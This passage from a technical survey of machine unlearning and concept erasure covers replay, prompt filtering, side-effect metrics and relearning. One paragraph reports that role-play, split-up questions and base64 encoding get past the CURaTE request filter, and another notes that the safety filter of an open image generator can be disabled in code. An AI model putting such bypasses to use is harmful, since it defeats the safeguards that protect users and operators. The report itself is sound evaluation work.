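$$(W+AB)h=Wh$$

whatever $A$ becomes. This is a null-space constraint computed from a few descriptions of the parent. It holds for each group separately, but the method then merges all the groups into one set of weights by further fitting, which need not preserve it exactly.

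Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts. After erasure with SuPLoRA, a classifier recognised 65.0 per cent of images of other objects, compared with 50.6 per cent for MACE, the method on which SuPLoRA builds. Most of the gain in the CLIP score for parent concepts came from fixing $B$, and the parent's directions seem to explain little of it. The score was 25.19 when both matrices were trained, 26.08 with a random fixed $B$, and 26.21 with the parent-based $B$.

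The merging step also uses COCO captions and unrelated concepts, so SuPLoRA still uses a retention set. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the erased concepts share no obvious parent.

### Replaying samples from the old model

A generative model can produce its own retention set. The developer samples from the model before the edit and then trains the edited version on those samples, a technique called generative replay.

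Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, brought replay to concept erasure from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones. They start from Bayes' rule, which relates the weights that suit only the retained data to those that suit all the data:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_r)=\log p(\theta\mid D_f,D_r)-\log p(D_f\mid\theta)+\text{constant}$$

The first term on the right favours weights close to the originals, and the second favours making the forget data unlikely. Lowering that likelihood directly failed in a small model of handwritten digits, which kept drawing the digit 0 and drew the others badly. Heng and Soh therefore train the model to produce substitute images, $q$, for the erased concept. With $\ell$ for the ordinary denoising loss, the method minimises

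$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,\ell(x\mid c_f)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta_0}}\,\ell(x\mid c_r)$$

where $c_f$ is the erased concept and $c_r$ a concept to keep. The last term is the replay. $F_i$ is the same measure of a weight's importance as in FisherEdit, but calculated on the model's own samples. No step needs the original training data.

The next table shows the result of erasing airplanes from a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Recall measures the variety of the images in the nine other classes. The last column is the average probability of "airplane" that a classifier assigns to the images the model generates for that class.

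| Version | FID, other classes | Recall, other classes | Probability of "airplane" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.67 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
| Selective Amnesia, λ = 10 | 9.08 | 0.767 | 0.156 |
| Weaker penalty, λ = 1 | 19.3 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| No replay, λ = 10 | 126 | 0.268 | 0.737 |

Without replay, the weighted penalty failed at both preservation and erasure. With replay, FID on CIFAR-10 improved slightly even though the images became less varied, so FID alone did not reveal the loss of variety. Heng and Soh attribute the reduced variety to mild overfitting. On another dataset, recall fell from 0.796 to 0.713, which they link to using only 5,000 replay samples.

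In Stable Diffusion, they replaced Brad Pitt with "a middle aged man". A face detector's average probability for Pitt fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Only 5.8 per cent of the images lacked a face, compared with 34.7 per cent for ESD. Other celebrities with similar features changed slightly. The method was less effective than ESD at removing nudity.

### Copied biases and contaminated samples

Replay treats the old model's output as correct. If the old model draws nearly all doctors as men, training on its samples will make the edited model do the same. The choice of prompts adds another bias, since subjects that nobody samples get no direct protection. Repeated edits can make this worse if each one samples from the previous edited model, because any loss of variety carries over. It is safer to sample once from the original model and store the results.

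The samples can also contain the erased material, even when the prompts do not name it. Heng and Soh found that the prompts that still produced nudity after their edit generally did not mention it, but named artists or figures associated with it. Training on the unedited model's samples for such prompts could teach the edited model to produce nudity again. If 1 per cent of 5,000 samples contain the erased concept, the edit trains on 50 examples of it. The developer should screen the samples themselves with a classifier and inspect uncertain cases by hand.

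Similar checks work for text. Niu and colleagues invented about 4,000 questions and answers on fictitious authors to replace TOFU's retention data. They compared numerical representations of the invented texts with those of the forget set. The highest similarity was 0.68, whereas paraphrases typically score at least 0.92. GPT-4 flagged under 3 per cent of the texts (at most about 120) as mentioning people or things from the forget set, and these would still need to be removed. *ReLearn* (2025), which trains a model on harmless replacement answers, also warns that generated text can introduce new private information.

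Segura-Kunsagi, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, avoid mixed samples in image classifiers by replaying internal representations instead of images. Before any removal request arrives, they fit a probability distribution to the representations of each class and store only its parameters. To remove a class, they then sample only from the distributions of the classes to keep. They try several types of distribution because representations in transformers, a common type of neural network, lie roughly on a sphere and do not fit the usual bell-shaped distribution.

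DISCERN outperformed other methods mainly when classes were removed in successive steps. After 20 successive deletions from one transformer, its combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.797. The method that did best when all the classes were removed at once fell from 0.918 to 0.048. Choosing a distribution for each class also made forgotten classes less likely to return. DISCERN needs the original data once, to fit the distributions. Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues tested it only on classifiers.

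Replay takes more computation than a simple weight penalty, because the developer must generate the samples and train on them. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) lists this repeated training and the difficulty of building a good generator for complex data as general concerns with replay. The difficulty of building a generator is smaller in concept erasure, which starts with a capable one. Estimating $F_i$ adds more computation in diffusion models, because it covers many denoising steps for each sample.

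### Detecting requests and leaving the weights alone

CURaTE, the prompt filter by Bae and colleagues, needs no anchor because it does not edit the language model. It uses a separate detector with about 109 million weights, which converts each text into a list of numbers.

To train the detector, Bae and colleagues took 6,000 ordinary questions and had a language model write paraphrases and lookalikes. A lookalike has similar wording but a different answer. This gave 18,000 pairs, each with a label $y$ of 1 for a paraphrase or 0 for a lookalike. With $d$ for one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts' representations, the loss for a pair is

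$$\tfrac12\big[y\,d^2+(1-y)\max(0,\,0.5-d)^2\big]$$

Training pulls paraphrases together and pushes lookalikes apart until their distance reaches 0.5. With $U$ for the detector's representation of a text and $f_i$ for the stored removal requests, the filter refuses a prompt $p$ if

$$\max_i\,\cos\big(U(p),U(f_i)\big)\ge\delta$$

The lookalikes are essential. When random questions replaced them, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 90 to 58 per cent.

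On TOFU, after three rounds of requests, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.509 to 0.043 for the removed authors and only from 0.973 to 0.961 for the retained ones. Scores can fall more on questions that resemble the requests. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misleading questions, the score on such questions fell from 0.70 to 0.59, although general knowledge scores hardly changed.

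Lowering the detector's threshold $\delta$ blocks more harmless questions, while raising it lets more unwanted answers through. Bae and colleagues used 0.8 on two benchmarks and 0.9 on the other two. They suggest 0.8 as a default and recommend watching the refusal rate when no labelled test questions are available.

Attackers can exploit the detector's reliance on meaning. At a threshold of 0.8, it caught 78 per cent of prompts that asked the model to play a role, but only 41 per cent of those that split the question into pieces. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these figures to 96 per cent and over 65 per cent. Encoding the question in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, largely defeated the detector.

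CURaTE processed a round of requests in 0.04 seconds, compared with roughly three to five minutes for methods that change the model's weights, and added 0.01 seconds to each prompt. An exact search of a million stored requests takes 0.62 seconds. A faster approximate search takes 0.12 seconds but finds only about 79 per cent of the ten closest matches, so it could miss some prompts.

This approach suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and mainly needs to stop users from seeing certain answers. The company can also use it immediately, while it prepares an edit or retrains the model. Bae and colleagues suggest retraining periodically to handle a large backlog of requests.

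A filter is not sufficient when the developer must remove the information from the model itself, as a strict deletion request may require, or plans to publish the weights. Bui and colleagues note that users can disable the safety filter of an open image generator by changing a few lines of code. For a privacy request, CURaTE also creates a new record, because the company must keep a representation of the request for as long as the filter runs.

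## Measuring damage to unrelated capabilities

An edit to the weights can damage any part of the model. Nobody can list everything the model should keep, so the developer has to decide where to look for damage.

A random sample of general questions can easily miss damage to a single subject. Suppose an edit unintentionally erases a model's knowledge of a subject that accounts for one in a thousand questions. A random test of 2,000 questions includes two on that subject on average, and about one such test in seven includes none. If the model gets both questions wrong, its score falls by 0.1 percentage points, far less than the sampling error of about 1.1 points. A useful test therefore concentrates on capabilities that are likely to be damaged, some closely related to the removed knowledge and others less so.

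### Why the test needs its own source

Testing on the retention set can make a damaged model look better than the original. Peleg and colleagues removed the Challenger disaster from Llama 3.2 3B, using questions on related subjects as the retention set. They tested the model on those questions and on new ones about subjects at the same distance from the target. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

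| Method | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| Gradient Difference | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 |
| JensUn++ | 24.1 | 32.0 |

NPO, PDU and Gradient Difference trained the model on the correct answers to the retention questions, so it learned answers it had not known. It also lost much of its other knowledge of related subjects. RMU and JensUn++ (Peleg and colleagues' method) only trained the model to keep its old behaviour on the retention questions, and both of their scores stayed within about four points of the original model's.

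New questions from the same source can make a method look better than it is if they share the wording or subjects of the training questions. Peleg and colleagues reduced this risk in their SUITE benchmark by having different language models write the training and test versions of the questions to be forgotten. They also sorted related subjects into 16 levels of closeness and kept the five most distant levels out of training. Tests of image generators have the same problem, because AdvUnlearn trains on COCO captions and most FID tests use them.

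### A test plan in rings

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure damage as a function of distance from the target. Let $U(\theta,c)$ be a model's accuracy on questions about concept $c$. The damage at distance $x$ from the target $c_e$ is the average loss over all concepts at that distance:

$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c:\,d(c_e,c)=x}\big[U(\theta_0,c)-U(\theta,c)\big]$$

One study built a test around the biology questions in WMDP to measure how damage varies with distance from the target topic. For each topic, the researchers retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles and had a language model write questions from them, 352,961 in all. They then tested eight erasing methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Damage was greatest near the target and, for most methods, shrank with distance. Gradient Difference and TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, lowered accuracy at every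 distance. Earlier tests of the same edited models on MMLU had found little loss.

The curves were nearly the same for three other base models, so the method seems to determine how damage spreads. Automatic measures of distance are sometimes wrong, though. For example, the Wikipedia neighbours of "Agent Orange" include a music album and the blood orange.

A developer without the resources for a full curve can test three rings and then the quality of open-ended output.

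| Ring | Language model, Challenger disaster removed | Image generator, "cat" removed |
|---|---|---|
| Close neighbours | The shuttle's earlier flights, the Columbia disaster | Tigers, lynxes, panthers |
| Items of the same kind | Other accidents, questions of the same form, "Challenger" in other names | Other animals |
| Distant skills | General knowledge, arithmetic, programming | Houses, vehicles, several objects in stated colours |
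| Open-ended quality | Free answers, summaries, use of a supplied document | Distortions, appearance, match to long prompts |

Each score should be reported alongside the unedited model's score. Stable Diffusion draws a recognisable ibex only 46 per cent of the time before any edit, so a score of 40 per cent afterwards is a small loss. When the target is a whole field, such as hazardous biology, some loss in the most closely related capabilities is intended, so the developer should decide before the edit how much is acceptable.

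### What EraseBench found in the close rings

EraseBench, the benchmark by Amara and colleagues at Google, has over 100 concepts and covers four kinds of relation:

- objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger;
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne;
- members of one category, such as a goldfish and a guppy;
- things that people usually mention together, such as a lock and a key.

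Amara and colleagues used each of five methods to erase one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion. For each concept, they used more than ten prompts, generated ten images per prompt, and classified the images with CLIP. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the related concept, which the model should have kept.

| Method | Look-alikes | Similar artists | Paired things |
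|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

Accuracy for members of one category fell from 92.1 per cent to 66.9 per cent with MACE, 60.1 with AdvUnlearn and 36.7 with Receler, which adds small trained layers to block the concept.

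UCE did the least damage, but it also erased the least. After UCE's edits, 41.8 per cent of images for erased objects in the look-alike group still showed the object, compared with 8.7 per cent for AdvUnlearn. A fair comparison of damage would require tuning the methods to erase equally well.

AdvUnlearn lost performance on similar artists even though it trains with a retention set. The set's COCO prompts contain little about painters, so poor coverage is a plausible cause. Training against attack prompts could also be a cause, since Receler does this too and lost even more on artists. Isolating the effect of coverage would require running AdvUnlearn twice with the same settings, adding painters to the retention set in only one run. Such additions can also bring back the erased concept, as in the trial with look-alikes.

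Some individual losses were also much larger than the averages. UCE lost only 2.3 points on look-alikes overall, but when it erased "goat", accuracy on "sheep" fell from 99 to 37 per cent.

### Distant concepts and image quality

After every published animal erasure in EraseBench, models still generated houses and hot air balloons with 100 per cent accuracy. This may be more because these subjects are easy than because the edits did little damage. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used a harder test that combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car". They generated images with the same random seeds before and after each edit. On prompts that the edit should not have affected, accuracy fell from about 92 per cent to between 53 and 68 per cent across six methods. Scores from four automatic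 checkers differed by no more than three percentage points on each method. Accuracy fell more for concepts closer to the erased concept.

Edits also made models worse at assigning properties to objects. After Saha and colleagues erased "couch", a model prompted for a blue couch and a potted plant produced a blue plant. A test that only checks whether the plant is present would miss this error.

An image can show a recognisable object and still have visible flaws. EraseBench measures this with a model trained on human ratings, which gives higher scores to images with fewer flaws. After UCE erased "cat", the score for images of related animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4. MACE and AdvUnlearn scored 73.5 and 74.6, so UCE's advantage in recognition did not extend to image quality.

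Amara and colleagues also used Gecko, a question-answering test in which a language model turns each prompt into questions and answers them from the image. For concepts that should have survived, the share of correct answers fell from 77.6 per cent to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE, all statistically significant losses. But AdvUnlearn did better than UCE on questions about whether a look-alike was present, with 83.1 per cent correct against 80.3 (the original model scored 89.0), so the ranking of methods depends partly on the measure.

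Eleven people each compared 50 pairs of images, one from the original model and one from the model edited with UCE. They preferred the original images for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. Their preference was weaker on how well the image matched its label, and they often answered "neutral". All eleven came from the researchers' own institution, but the order within each pair was random. Nine other people gave similar judgements on AdvUnlearn.

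### Why FID and CLIP scores barely move

Papers on concept erasure usually report much smaller changes than these. In *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), for example, when the existing method EraseAnything removed "church", the CLIP score on 10,000 COCO captions fell only from 30.87 to 30.02, and FID rose from 21.32 to 23.86. According to the same paper, FID on a general dataset typically varies little with the concept erased. It is therefore a weak test of side effects that differ from one concept to another.

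The average CLIP score on COCO captions can miss damage to other concepts, partly because most COCO concepts are only weakly related to the erased one, as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out. Averaging also hides damage that affects only a few captions. If 1 per cent of the captions concern a damaged subject, and their CLIP scores drop from 31 to 20, the average falls by only 0.11.

The CLIP score also has a narrow range in practice. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compared UCE with gradient ascent on concepts unrelated to the target. Their CLIP scores differed by only 2.4 points (31.2 for UCE and 28.8 for gradient ascent), but a classifier recognised the right concept in 75.0 per cent of UCE's images and 52.2 per cent of gradient ascent's.

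FID also depends on how many images a researcher uses, so readers can't compare values between papers that used different numbers of images. In *Differential Vector Erasure*, the unedited model scored 115.27 with 480 captions and 21.32 with 10,000. After the paper's method erased "nudity", FID seemed to improve to 108.99 with 480 captions, but got slightly worse with 10,000, at 21.70.

FID is more useful when calculated for one concept at a time. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) erases Snoopy, then reports separate FID values for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu and dogs.

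### The same blind spot in language models

MMLU has the same weakness for language models. Peleg and colleagues removed four subjects from Llama 3.2 3B, one at a time: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The closest questions in the table concern other facts about the same person or thing, such as the date of the shuttle's first flight.

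| Method | MMLU | All retained questions | Closest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 58.0 | 53.2 | 44.0 |
| Gradient Difference | 57.2 | 47.4 | 17.3 |
| NPO | 58.2 | 43.3 | 24.0 |
| JensUn | 58.9 | 50.0 | 25.3 |
| PDU | 58.5 | 51.8 | 30.7 |
| JensUn++ | 57.8 | 51.6 | 38.7 |

MMLU scores stayed within a point of their original value throughout, while accuracy on the closest questions fell by as much as 27 points. Scores on those questions move in steps of 1.33 points, which suggests there were about 75 of them. JensUn++ would then have lost only four correct answers, which could be chance, whereas Gradient Difference would have lost 20.

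RMU disrupted answers to harmless questions containing the word "Challenger" whenever the word was capitalized, but not when it was in lower case. A test should therefore include the target's name in unrelated senses, both capitalized and in lower case.

To check the models' writing, Peleg and colleagues had a language model compare the original and edited models' answers to 100 ordinary requests. NPO scored 37.5 and JensUn++ scored 48.5, where 50 presumably means equal quality, but NPO had the higher MMLU score.

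### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Most benchmarks test forgotten and retained material separately, but a user's question can involve both. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a biological weapon.

The BLUR benchmark tests overlap between forget questions and retained questions by joining one of each in a single prompt. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, for instance, a prompt contains a question about what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised, followed by one about a kingdom in *His Dark Materials*, an unrelated series. The score is the share of the original model's answer to the retained question that reappears, in order, in the edited model's output.

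With gradient ascent, this score fell from 0.31 for the retained question alone to 0.14 for the combined prompt. For models that had unlearned famous people from RWKU, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Some of the drop may come from the format, because any model may word its answer differently when asked two questions. Hu, Kale and colleagues give no score for the unedited model on the combined prompts, so the share of the drop caused by the edit is unknown.

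BLUR also puts terms from the forgotten field into MMLU questions as wrong options. One algebra question, for example, offers "Mpro", the name of a viral protein, as an answer. This lowered RMU's accuracy from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent. Gradient ascent was unaffected, probably because it had already made such terms improbable.

### Losing the use of a fact supplied in the prompt

Removing a fact from a model should not stop the model from using that fact when it appears in a prompt. For example, after a company removes someone's records from a model, that person may paste them into a prompt and ask for a summary. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by removing 5 per cent of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, then asking about them with the answer included in the prompt. On Gemma 2B, all six methods tested lowered the score by at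 least 15.5 per cent, and the model treated with RMU produced strings of meaningless syllables.

They repaired this by adding a third term to the edit's objective. For a question $q$ with the supporting text $t$ in the prompt, the term keeps the edited model close to the original:

$$\lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,t)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid q,t)\big)$$

This needs only the forget examples and the old model's outputs, so it also works for edits made without a retention set. The table shows a language model's scores for the answers, from 0 to 1.

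| Method on Gemma 2B | Fact not in the prompt | Fact in the prompt | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| RMU with the added term | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| NPO with the added term | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| UNDIAL with the added term | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

The near-perfect scores come from supporting texts that were also in the training data. When Peng and colleagues embedded the fact in long or contradictory passages, scores fell but stayed well above those of the plain methods. With NPO, the added term also slightly weakened forgetting.

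### Why the lowest forget score is not the best

As on the BBC news articles, a retrained reference scores above zero on TOFU's forget set. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a retrained reference revealed the answer to 23.75 per cent of direct questions about TOFU authors it had never seen, compared with 98.25 per cent for the original model. When asked how Baku had inspired one author, the reference mentioned the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, which is close to the correct answer. TOFU's invented biographies follow patterns that a model can learn from the other authors.

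The model trained with Gradient Difference revealed nothing on the same questions, but mostly because it wrote text that the reference model would almost never produce. A model can also score low on a multiple-choice test because it doesn't choose any of the options. After NPO removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr 7B, the model answered 0.9 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it named one of the four options only 4 per cent of the time.

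When Kim and colleagues used NPO to remove economics, law and physics, the model gave no valid answers on econometrics or jurisprudence, neighbouring subjects it should have kept. Tests that compare only the probabilities of the answer options would miss this, so a developer should record how often the model gives any valid answer, on retained questions as well as forgotten ones.

### How composite scores hide losses

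EraseBench combines three percentages into one score: how often the erased concept still appears ($E$), how often its synonyms still appear ($G$), and how often related concepts survive ($S$). The score is their harmonic mean, with the first two reversed so that higher is better:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100-E}+\frac{1}{100-G}+\frac{1}{S}}$$

| Look-alike group | Erased concept (E) | Synonyms (G) | Related concepts (S) | Composite |
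|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 16.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 49.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 69.9 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 77.6 |

AdvUnlearn's composite score is 20 points higher than UCE's, even though AdvUnlearn does much more damage to related concepts, because two of the score's three parts measure erasure. The composite is a reasonable summary for someone who mainly wants thorough erasure, but a developer can't use it to tell which method does the least damage.

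A composite score made only of retained abilities can also hide a loss in one of them. In Peleg and colleagues' tests, PDU had the best average over all retained questions but lost 13 points on the closest ones, compared with five for JensUn++. On TOFU, SHRED had higher composite utility than the retrained reference, even though its knowledge of the retained authors had declined. A composite also misses damage to abilities it leaves out. On Gemma, RMU had the highest utility of the three plain methods, at 0.60, but its model could not use a fact it was given.

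### What to report

A report on an edit should let readers find the damage as well as the average. The following practices make that possible.

- Fix the test items and their groups before the edit, and keep them out of both training and the choice of settings. Otherwise a developer can, even unintentionally, pick the groups that did well.
- Run every item on the unedited model too, with the same random seeds for images. If a retrained reference exists, include its scores.
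- Give each ring's score, the worst group's score and the number of items in each group. With 400 questions, the standard error is at most 2.5 points. The worst of many small groups will look bad partly by chance, so test it again on new items.
- Repeat the whole edit with several seeds and report the spread. Generating several images per prompt shows how much one model's output varies, but not how much the result varies from one edit to the next.
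- Put the amount of forgetting next to the damage, and compare methods at similar levels of forgetting.
- Count invalid answers, gibberish and refusals separately from wrong answers.
- For FID, state the number of images and what they were compared with.

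## Testing whether erased material comes back

Erased knowledge can return when someone trains the edited model further, even on data that does not contain it. Researchers call this benign relearning when the new data is harmless. People routinely fine-tune models, for example to teach them a company's products or a new drawing style, so a developer who tests a model only right after the edit can miss a failure that appears in ordinary use.

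### The first findings

Early studies found that a little training on the forget set restores a language model's knowledge of it. Training on other data can also restore it, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Hu, Fu and colleagues removed a passage of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* from a model, then fine-tuned it on machine-written descriptions of the characters. The descriptions contained only general facts, such as Harry's date of birth, but the model reproduced the passage again. Deeb and Roger removed a model's knowledge of the business questions in MMLU and restored it by training on other subjects, such as chemistry.

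Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found the same effect in image generators and called it concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each edited model on unrelated images from the same domain. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. The table gives the percentage of generated images in which a classifier detected the erased content before and after this fine-tuning.

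| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | model unusable |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

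Some of the high final figures are weak evidence of relearning, because the method had erased little to begin with. With SalUn, the model still drew the objects in 83 per cent of images before any fine-tuning. EraseDiff is the clearest failure, since it erased the celebrities and objects almost perfectly, but fine-tuning then undid most of the erasure.

Erased celebrities and objects came back least with UCE. It calculates new weights with a formula instead of training, and maps the erased name directly to a general term such as "a person". Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that this explains its stability. MACE, which combines a formula with training, ranked between UCE and most of the trained methods on celebrities. That fits their explanation, but seven methods are too few to settle it.

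Erased material can return after very little training. In a separate run that used MACE to erase ten celebrities, the classifier recognised them in 12 per cent of images after 20 steps of fine-tuning.

Erased objects also appeared, though rarely, in response to prompts for other things. For example, a fine-tuned model from which MACE had erased automobiles generated one when prompted for an airplane. Such errors occurred with four of the seven methods, and in fewer than 1 per cent of 2,000 prompts even for the worst method.

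Suriyakumar and colleagues had no reference model retrained without the erased material. This matters little for celebrities, because pictures of ten people could hardly teach a model what 100 others look like, so the knowledge must have survived the edit.

Work in 2025 and 2026 turned to which data causes relearning, and to how much of it is a real failure of the edit.

### Why training on one thing restores another

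Suppose a user fine-tunes the edited model on an example $b$, and let $f$ be a forgotten item. Write $g_b$ and $g_f$ for the gradients of the ordinary loss on each. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_b$, which changes the loss on $f$ by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_f\approx-\eta\,g_f\cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point partly the same way, the loss on $f$ falls and the forgotten answer becomes more likely, even if $b$ does not contain it. If they are at right angles, the loss on $f$ does not change to first order.

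Screening retention sets for gradient conflict uses the same product. The examples that an edit damages most are therefore likely to be the ones that bring the erased material back, although the gradients change as the weights change.

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, worked this out in more detail for knowledge-graph embeddings. These models store facts such as "Paris, capital of, France" by giving every entity and every relation a list of numbers. A fact's score depends on only three lists, so its gradient is easy to calculate. Products of such gradients, taken between every pair of facts, form a table called the tangent kernel. With it, the effect of a whole run of fine-tuning on the score of a forgotten fact is approximately

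$$\Delta s_f\approx-\phi_f^\top\Phi^\top\big(\Phi\Phi^\top+\sigma I\big)^{-1}r$$

Here $\phi_f$ is the gradient of the forgotten fact's score, and the rows of $\Phi$ are the gradients for the facts in the new training data. The number $\sigma$ shrinks as training gets longer. The list $r$ gives how far the edit moved each training fact's score. Relearning therefore requires both that the forgotten fact's gradient overlap with the training facts' gradients and that the edit changed some of the training facts' scores. A training fact whose score did not change has a zero entry in $r$ and does not itself contribute to relearning.

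The two-weight model illustrates both factors. After the smallest edit, its weights are $(0,1)$ and its output for the forget input $(1,0)$ is 0. A user then trains it on the input $(0.6,0.8)$, whose correct output is 1.4. The model outputs 0.8, so $r=-0.6$, and the new input's overlap with the forget input is 0.6. Training until the error disappears moves the weights to $(0.36,1.48)$, which raises the output for the forget input from 0 to 0.36.

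A careless edit might also have halved the second weight, leaving $(0,0.5)$. The output for the forget input is still 0, so that output alone doesn't distinguish the two edits. However, the error on the training input is now 1.0 instead of 0.6, and the same fine-tuning raises the forget output to 0.60. Collateral damage leaves a larger error for later training to correct, and correcting it also restores erased material.

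Fazel and colleagues found this pattern in their embedding models, where a low score marks a fact as true. To make the model forget a fact, an edit raises the fact's score by changing the embeddings of its entities. This also raises the scores of other true facts about those entities. Further training on those other facts moves the embeddings back.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a proof, for a simplified diffusion model that predicts noise by multiplying the noisy image by a matrix $W$. They conclude that an erased concept must start to return whenever the fine-tuning directions overlap with the erased ones. The mathematics supports less than that. If the edit has set $W$ to zero along the erased directions, the gradient there is exactly

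$$-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

where $P_C$ projects onto those directions and $1-\alpha_t$ is the variance of the added noise. No part of this depends on the fine-tuning images. It arises because the model has to predict noise in every direction, so training on any images at all will change $W$ there. Learning to predict noise again is different from learning a face again, and the proof does not connect the two. The experiments are much stronger evidence than the theory.

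### Shared sentence form and shared topic

The BLUR benchmark tested language models with fine-tuning texts at three levels of relevance to the erased material. As one might expect, the more relevant texts restored more of it.

Yoon and colleagues found two problems with that comparison. The three sets had different sizes, and BLUR trained for one pass through each, so some models took more training steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest score, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum"-style placeholder text restored about as much as paragraphs about Harry did.

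They then tested form against topic on TOFU. They removed ten invented authors from Llama 2 7B, and used as targets the questions that ask for an author's full name. Most of these give the author's place and date of birth. They fine-tuned the edited model on one of two sets:

- other questions about the same ten authors, for example about their birthplaces or awards;
- questions in the same form as the targets, asking for the full names of authors who were never removed.

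The second set was about twice as similar to the target questions as the first (0.45 against 0.23), by the character-edit measure that Chang and Lee used for syntactic neighbours. The table shows how often the answers contained the removed author's exact name.

| Fine-tuning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same form | Retrained reference, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
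| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The last column rules out the possibility that the fine-tuning data gave the names away. The edited model must have kept them.

Part of the explanation is that an answer such as "The author's full name is Xin Lee Williams" consists mostly of a stock opening, which unlearning made improbable faster than the name. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening, the model gave the correct name about 90 per cent of the time, although it no longer did so when it had to begin the answer itself. Fine-tuning on questions of the same form restores the opening, and the name follows. Consistent with this account, the gradients of the same-form questions were much closer to the targets' gradients than those of the same-author questions were.

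Models taught to refuse through "I don't know" training or DPO regained the names faster than models edited with gradient ascent or NPO. This would be expected if refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins.

The experiment varies more than form and topic. The same-form questions also ask for the same kind of fact as the targets, a name. The questions about the same authors give the name and ask for the birthplace, the reverse of the targets. Language models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned, which may partly explain why that set restored nothing.

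In a second experiment, on real knowledge, Yoon and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B, and chose ten short questions as targets. Training the model on paragraphs about Harry had little effect on its scores, even though the paragraphs directly or partly answered five of the questions. Training it on questions of the same form about other fiction, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", brought the scores back to around their original level, sometimes above it. Some of this gain may come from recovering the general ability to answer short questions, which gradient ascent had probably damaged. The experiment did not include a model retrained without Harry Potter, so it could not separate this recovery from the return of erased knowledge.

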